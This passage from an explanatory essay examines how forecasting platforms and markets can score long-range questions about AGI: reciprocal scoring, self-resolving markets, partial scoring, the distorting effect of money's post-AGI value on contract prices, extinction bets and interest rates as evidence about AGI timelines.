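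Chains also give traders a reason to manipulate prices. Someone with a large position in this year's market could push next year's price when it determines the payout. Basing the payout on an average of that price over several weeks would make manipulation more expensive, but traders would still have to watch for it at every link.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Forecasters can also earn rewards for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which two teams of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person's pay depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If they expect the other team to try to be accurate, their best strategy is to do the same. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice that people can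 settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick web search would give 100 million, and serious modelling would give 500 million. If all three say zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

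The lazy answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work and that careful work leads everyone to the same number. The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk shows that the second condition is hard to meet for distant questions.

A forecaster also has a reason to ignore good evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on their answers in advance, so organisers may need to keep the teams anonymous.

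Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that accuracy wouldn't affect its prizes. Seventeen superforecasters also took part.

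| Group | Median error of best guesses | Median error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are standardised so that zero is the average of the unscored group, and lower is better. For best guesses, scoring forecasters on how closely they matched the panel worked as well as scoring them on outcomes. It worked slightly less well for the full ranges, which also included high and low estimates.

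The experiment offers encouraging evidence about effort but weaker evidence about distant questions. The forecasts looked less than a month ahead, and the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. If they were also the panel, as seems likely, those prizes gave the panel a reason to be accurate. On a question about 2050, the panel's only incentive might be to match somebody else's forecasts.

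A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies such as mask mandates and school closures. Neither team could see the other's work. Their rankings of the policies by estimated lives saved in 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters were much less accurate about pandemic deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. Scoring on outcomes might have led to the same mistakes, since the pandemic was hard to predict. But the result shows that separate teams can agree closely about policies while both misjudge the situation. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had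 sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest the same approach for rating how informative a question is. A platform could also use this approach, instead of a truth serum, to reward forecasters for the conditional forecasts that proxies require.

### A market that ends without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market in which the last forecast replaces the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, it pays each forecaster according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, judged against the final forecast.

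If r is the final probability, q the forecaster's and q₀ the one before it, the payment is

r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose the forecast stands at 20% and someone moves it to 30%. With natural logarithms, she earns 0.08 points if the final forecast is 40%, and loses 0.05 if it is 15%.

This gives her a reason to exaggerate, because later forecasters learn from her report and she earns more when the final forecast is both confident and close to hers. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by paying the last few forecasters a flat fee. Everyone else then has enough forecasters after them that a misleading report would have little effect on the final forecast. Since the market closes at random, nobody knows whether they are among the last few.

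More later forecasters are needed when each one knows less. Suppose each has one independent clue about the answer, and the clues point the right way 70% of the time. Under the paper's formula, 45 later forecasters are then enough to guarantee that a false report moves the final forecast by less than one percentage point on average. If the clues are right 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 forecasters, and at 55% it requires 461. Most people's evidence about 2050 is probably weak, so a market on a distant question might have to be very large to keep forecasters honest.

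Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest. If everyone instead repeats the same number regardless of what they know, forecasters after the first earn nothing because they don't improve on the previous forecast. This is an advantage over simpler schemes that pay people for agreeing.

The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have clues that are independent of one another given the answer. Real forecasters read the same reports and may share the same mistakes. If most of them trust a flawed model that gives 60%, moving the forecast from 20% to 60% earns a reward, and moving it back to 30% loses points. The paper contains no experiments, and Srinivasan and colleagues consider tests with real forecasters the most important next step.

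A faster version would score each person against someone a fixed number of places later, so that payments arrive while the market is still open. But this allows forecasters to collude for rewards that are, in theory, unlimited. If they alternate between 0% and 100%, each can appear to correct the previous person completely and agree with the one who determines their pay.

### Scoring the years that have passed

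Partial scoring means scoring the part of a forecast whose outcome is already known. If forecasters are asked when something will happen, and it hasn't happened by 2032, any earlier dates they predicted can be scored as wrong.

Suppose two people forecast the year of the first human landing on Mars. One gives a 40% chance that it will come before 2032 and the other gives 10%. The logarithmic score for the year 2038, for example, splits into two parts:

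log P(2038) = log P(not before 2032) + log P(2038 | not before 2032)

If nobody has landed by the start of 2032, a platform can already award the first part of the score, which is log 0.6, or −0.51, for the first forecaster and log 0.9, or −0.11, for the second. The rest can't be above zero, so these are also the highest totals they can still reach.

A platform could score forecasters every year, treating each year as a small question about whether the event will happen that year if it hasn't happened yet. The yearly scores add up to exactly what a forecaster would have received at the end. Each yearly score is proper, so even an impatient forecaster does best by stating her real belief. The corrected time-averaged score doesn't guarantee this.

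Partial scoring also corrects the misleading early record of long deadline questions, because it counts the questions on which nothing has happened yet. In the earlier example of 1,000 such questions, the forecaster who exaggerated by saying 90% at first looked better than the one who correctly said 30%. Suppose each forecaster gives an event the same chance of happening in each of the 23 years if it has not happened already. Under partial scoring, the 30% forecaster then averages −0.27 after five years and the 90% forecaster averages −0.53, so the better forecaster leads from early on.

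The method also works for quantities that can never fall, such as the number of people who have ever been to Mars. If that number has reached 12 by 2040, every forecast below 12 for 2050 is already wrong. The method doesn't work for quantities that can fall, such as the population living on Mars.

Its main weakness is that it rewards people only for their predictions about years that have passed. If two forecasters both give a landing before 2032 a 2% chance, their scores in 2032 will be equal, even if one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2090. A platform also has to collect probabilities for many dates, which takes more work than collecting a single probability for 2050.

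### When the answer is likely to come early

Chained markets benefit most when people expect to know the answer years before the stated date. Once the answer is known, traders have no good reason to keep a wrong price, which weakens the main objection to these markets, that an error can last until the final link.

Suppose again that Yes costs 60 cents but has only a 30% chance of being right, and that the platform pays full interest. A trader buys No for 40 cents and keeps renewing her position. On average it will be worth 70 cents when the answer becomes known. If that takes five years, she gains about 12% a year on top of the interest. If it takes until 2050, she gains about 2.5% a year. A single long contract with full interest would give her the same return if she could find a buyer at that point, but a chain pays her in cash every year. Without interest, a chain helps much less, because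 even if Yes were certain, it would trade well below a dollar while many links remained.

Scoring forecasters against other forecasters works better when the final forecasts come after the answer is known. A tournament could compare today's forecasts for 2050 with the forecast the crowd makes in 2035. If AGI or a decisive experiment has answered the question by then, this comparison is almost as good as scoring on the outcome.

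Proxies benefit from early answers only if someone can name the revealing event in advance, which is easier for a rocket test than for something an AGI might discover. Partial scoring benefits the least. A landing in 2031 would complete the score immediately, but if someone proved that no landing was possible before 2050, forecasters would still have to wait out the remaining years for their full score.

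A platform could combine several of these methods. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would use proxies, scoring against other forecasters and payments based on current prices for claims that reach as far as 2050. The system would label these early scores as provisional and keep them separate from checks against facts, so it could correct a forecaster's record as soon as the answer became known, even if the question stayed open until 2050.

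## Payoffs that are worth more or less after AGI

Early payment does little for a forecaster if the money has lost its value by the time it arrives. AGI could make a dollar nearly worthless, or more valuable than it is today. Either way, a contract's price can differ from the event's probability even if the platform pays full interest.

### When a dollar is worth less in one outcome

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2050. A trader puts the probability at p. An extra dollar would be worth m₁ to her if the answer is Yes and m₀ if it is No. If she buys a Yes at price c, she gains 1 − c dollars if AGI arrives and loses c dollars if it doesn't. She breaks even on average when

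p·m₁(1 − c) = (1 − p)·m₀·c

Solving for c gives the price at which she has no reason to trade:

price = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If a dollar is worth the same in both cases, the price equals p. But suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance and thinks AGI would make money worth a fifth as much to her. The price is then 0.10/0.60, or about 17 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that she thought AGI was unlikely.

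Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. A dollar would then be worth a fifth as much to a trader whom AGI makes five times richer. In one calculation in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) instead assume that a dollar's value falls with the square of a person's consumption. That would make the dollar worth a twenty-fifth as much, and the price would be about 4 cents.

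| Value of a dollar if Yes, relative to No | Price if p is 20% | Price if p is 50% | Price if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| One twenty-fifth | 1 cent | 4 cents | 14 cents |
| One fifth | 5 cents | 17 cents | 44 cents |
| The same | 20 cents | 50 cents | 80 cents |
| Three times as much | 43 cents | 75 cents | 92 cents |

The last row might apply to someone who expects to lose her job if AGI arrives. She would pay up to 75 cents for a 50% chance of a dollar, because the contract insures her against losing her income. The market price therefore depends partly on who is trading. A price of 5 cents could come from people who give AGI a 5% chance, or from people who give it a 20% chance and expect it to make them rich.

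Questions that don't mention AGI can have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AGI will make money worthless before 2050, and thinks half of those futures include a Mars colony. In the other 70% of futures, she gives a colony a 10% chance. Her probability for the colony is 22%, but she would pay only 10 cents for a Yes, because she can use her winnings only if money still has value. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the relative prices of two assets that pay on the same date depend only on what investors expect in futures where money still has some value.

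### Is money worth anything after AGI?

Some people expect AGI to make savings pointless. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to spend them. If a friendly superintelligence gave everyone whatever they wanted, savings would hardly matter. Andrews and Farboodi note that a future dollar could be worth nothing in both cases.

Others expect money to matter more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which all income eventually goes to owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, and none goes to human work. People who couldn't earn a living would depend on what they already owned or on what others gave them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people will control AI labour in proportion to their wealth when it arrives, which gives them a strong reason to build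 up wealth beforehand. Ozzie Gooen, who proposed judging forecasts after AGI, also expects money to stay valuable. Someone with a millionth of all resources might get a millionth of everything AGI produces, and even people living in luxury may care how much they own.

A third possibility is that AGI changes the value of a dollar only a little. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the US economy to be about 25% larger in 2050 under rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. If a trader's income rose by the same proportion, a dollar would be worth about 80% as much to her. She would then pay 44 cents for a contract that pays $1 if rapid progress happens, even if she thought the chance was 50%. For a trader who shares the economists' view, this 6-cent distortion is smaller than many ordinary trading errors.

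A trader who is unsure which view is right should average the values of a dollar under each, weighted by how likely she thinks each view is. Suppose she thinks that after AGI a dollar has a 70% chance of being worthless to her and a 30% chance of being worth four times as much. On average it would be worth 1.2 times as much as without AGI. If she thinks AGI is 50% likely, she would pay up to about 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it arrives, even though that dollar would probably be worthless to her.

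A critic of Gooen's proposal objected that a chance of non-payment acts like a tax on better forecasting. Gooen replied with an example in which there is a 50% chance that everyone dies within a week, and a $50 investment pays $70 in two weeks. In dollars alone, the investor loses $15 on average. But if she wasn't going to spend the $50 that week, she loses nothing useful if everyone dies and gains $20 if they live.

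Gooen's reply works for money that people would have saved anyway, but not for time. A forecaster who spends a month researching a question gives up that month whether or not anyone survives to pay her. Gooen accepted that this objection had some force. The chance of non-payment may matter little for a contract that takes little research, but it is a real deterrent in a tournament that depends on careful work, as the critic argued.

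### Markets on human extinction

Manifold's users have created many markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year, but the prices don't reliably measure the risk. A Yes holder can't collect if the answer is Yes, so m₁ is zero and the formula gives a price of zero whether the risk is 1% or 90%. A No holder wins in every future in which anyone can collect, so even a trader who thinks extinction is likely has a reason to buy No. If the price stays at 10 cents, traders may be using play money to express an opinion, or they may think the gain from buying No is too small to be worth the wait.

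People could instead bet on smaller disasters, such as an AI accident that kills ten million people. Nearly everyone would survive to settle the bet, and the prices for disasters of different sizes might show how quickly the risk falls as the death toll rises. For wars and epidemics, it falls fairly regularly. But some people who worry about AI expect few serious accidents before a sudden catastrophe. If they are right, smaller disasters would give little warning of it.

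Platforms that score forecasters without money avoid only part of the problem. Forecasters on Metaculus don't have to ask what a dollar would buy after AGI, but nobody will receive a score if humanity dies out. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives extinction a 20% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if people survive, while one who says 0% gets none. Saying 0% therefore earns forecasters the best score they can live to see, whatever they believe. Metaculus encourages people to give their true beliefs on such questions anyway, and many probably do, because a small loss of points decades from now is a weak reason to lie. Scoring forecasters against one another could reward them in the meantime.

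### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is to reverse the order of payment. Econlib (2012), an economics site, called this an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. For each dollar received now, the pessimist might promise to repay $2 in 12 years with some collateral, or $4 without it.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

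For Caplan, the bet is a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Suppose Yudkowsky spends the $100 immediately and could otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation. The $200 repayment is then worth $136 today, so the bet makes sense for him only if he sees less than a 73% chance of having to repay it, or more than a 27% chance that AI ends the world before repayment is due. But someone who would otherwise borrow at 6% above inflation should accept the bet even if he sees no risk at all, because its interest rate is lower.

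The bet also reveals little about how likely the optimist thinks the end of the world is. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100, the end of the world would make those savings as useless as Yudkowsky's promise to repay him. He only has to compare the two in futures where people survive, so he could have made the same bet while thinking the danger was high. His main risk is that Yudkowsky won't repay.

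That risk makes larger bets difficult. If the pessimist sets aside the money he owes, he can't spend it before the end and gains very little from being right. Otherwise, the optimist has to trust him to repay it. Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that only one other person, Greg Colbourn, has accepted a similar offer from him, at $250 now against $500 later. Colbourn gave AGI about a 90% chance of leading to doom and expected it within five years. In a larger bet modelled on Caplan's, another optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and had a rental house he could sell if necessary, but he had trouble finding a way to guarantee repayment.

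Prepayment helps less if AGI goes well. If everyone were rich, Yudkowsky could repay $200 without noticing, and Caplan might hardly notice receiving it. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with the same problem. Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically for better or worse, wins $5,000 if, among other possibilities, world output at least quadruples by the end of 2044. If his own income also quadrupled, the $5,000 might be worth only as much to him as $1,250 is today, so he should want better odds than his probability of winning alone would suggest.

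### Asking the survivors

Isaac King's play-money Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, pays only if humanity survives. King plans to poll philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters and any superintelligences that count as experts in 2100 on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. If King has died, whoever is responsible for the market should run the same poll. A stored copy of the market shows a price of 38%.

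Both sides can collect in the same futures, so traders no longer have to avoid Yes just because they would be dead if they were right. But only survivors can judge the answer. Suppose that in 2023 AI was equally likely to be hard to control, with a 60% risk of catastrophe, or easy to control, with a 2% risk. The right estimate on that evidence was 31%. Humanity survives more often if control is easy, so control was hard in only 29% of the futures where it survives. If the experts in 2100 know which was true and answer 60% or 2% to match, their average answer will be about 19%.

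The bias disappears if the experts use only the evidence available in 2023 and answer 31%. That is closer to the market's question, but it is hard to do after learning the outcome. One trader expected the hindsight bias to be enormous. Another replied that people had estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which they also survived, without such a large bias. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because records from 1962 show how close the two sides came to war, while a safe AI may leave no comparable evidence of how easily it could have been dangerous.

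### Do interest rates already reflect AGI?

Buyers of long-term government bonds make a deal much like Caplan's. They give up money now to be repaid at a time when the money may or may not be useful to them. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates should therefore indicate whether investors expect advanced AI soon. People who expect to be much richer or dead by the time they are repaid have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them a higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate to persuade them to lend.

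Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), illustrates this with a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ depends on people's impatience and any risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in early 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

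Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries, they also found that real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. This supports the theory for ordinary changes in growth, but it is weaker evidence about AGI because the surveys contain no expectations of growth near 30%.

Real rates have since risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the US 30-year real rate at around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high. The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

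As a rough calculation, suppose investors would accept 2% a year without AGI, but see a 10% chance that AGI will make money worthless within ten years. They would pay 74 cents today for a dollar in ten years, a yield of 3.1%. If they saw a 50% chance, they would pay 41 cents, a yield of 9.3%. If the theory is right, today's rate is consistent with a modest chance that AGI will make money worthless by 2036, but is far too low for an even chance.

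The recent rise may have little to do with such expectations. Investors told Robertson that heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies was a leading cause. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI, mostly because of expected growth. They considered inflation and government deficits more important.

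Studies of how bonds react to AI news suggest the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier. With so few releases, leaving out two or three can make the result statistically insignificant, though the direction remains the same.

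*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) similarly found that estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI news, even though they have risen by about one point since 2020. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

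Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each AI release made investors expect slower growth or consider extinction or extreme abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who save much of what they gain, and their savings would push interest rates down. It may also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, although the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

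Maresca offers another explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to people who own shares. Others may lose income from work, so they value a safe dollar more and accept a low return to get one. Maresca's earlier model, in which wealth determines who controls AI labour, had the opposite result, with one-year interest rates of 10% to 16% before AGI arrives. The two models differ mainly in who benefits from AGI and how, which nobody knows yet.

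Chow and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions. If AI keeps creating new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however much people already consume. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Rates might also stay low if people care only about having more than their neighbours, or if they ignore futures in which they die, since they can't do anything about those futures.

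Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, and the recent rise is weak evidence for it. Bond prices are also not enough to work out the probability of AGI, p, from the price of an AGI contract. A bond pays whether or not AGI arrives, so its price reflects only the average value of a future dollar, p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the dollar's value with and without AGI. A reader would also need to know how much more or less a dollar is worth if AGI arrives.
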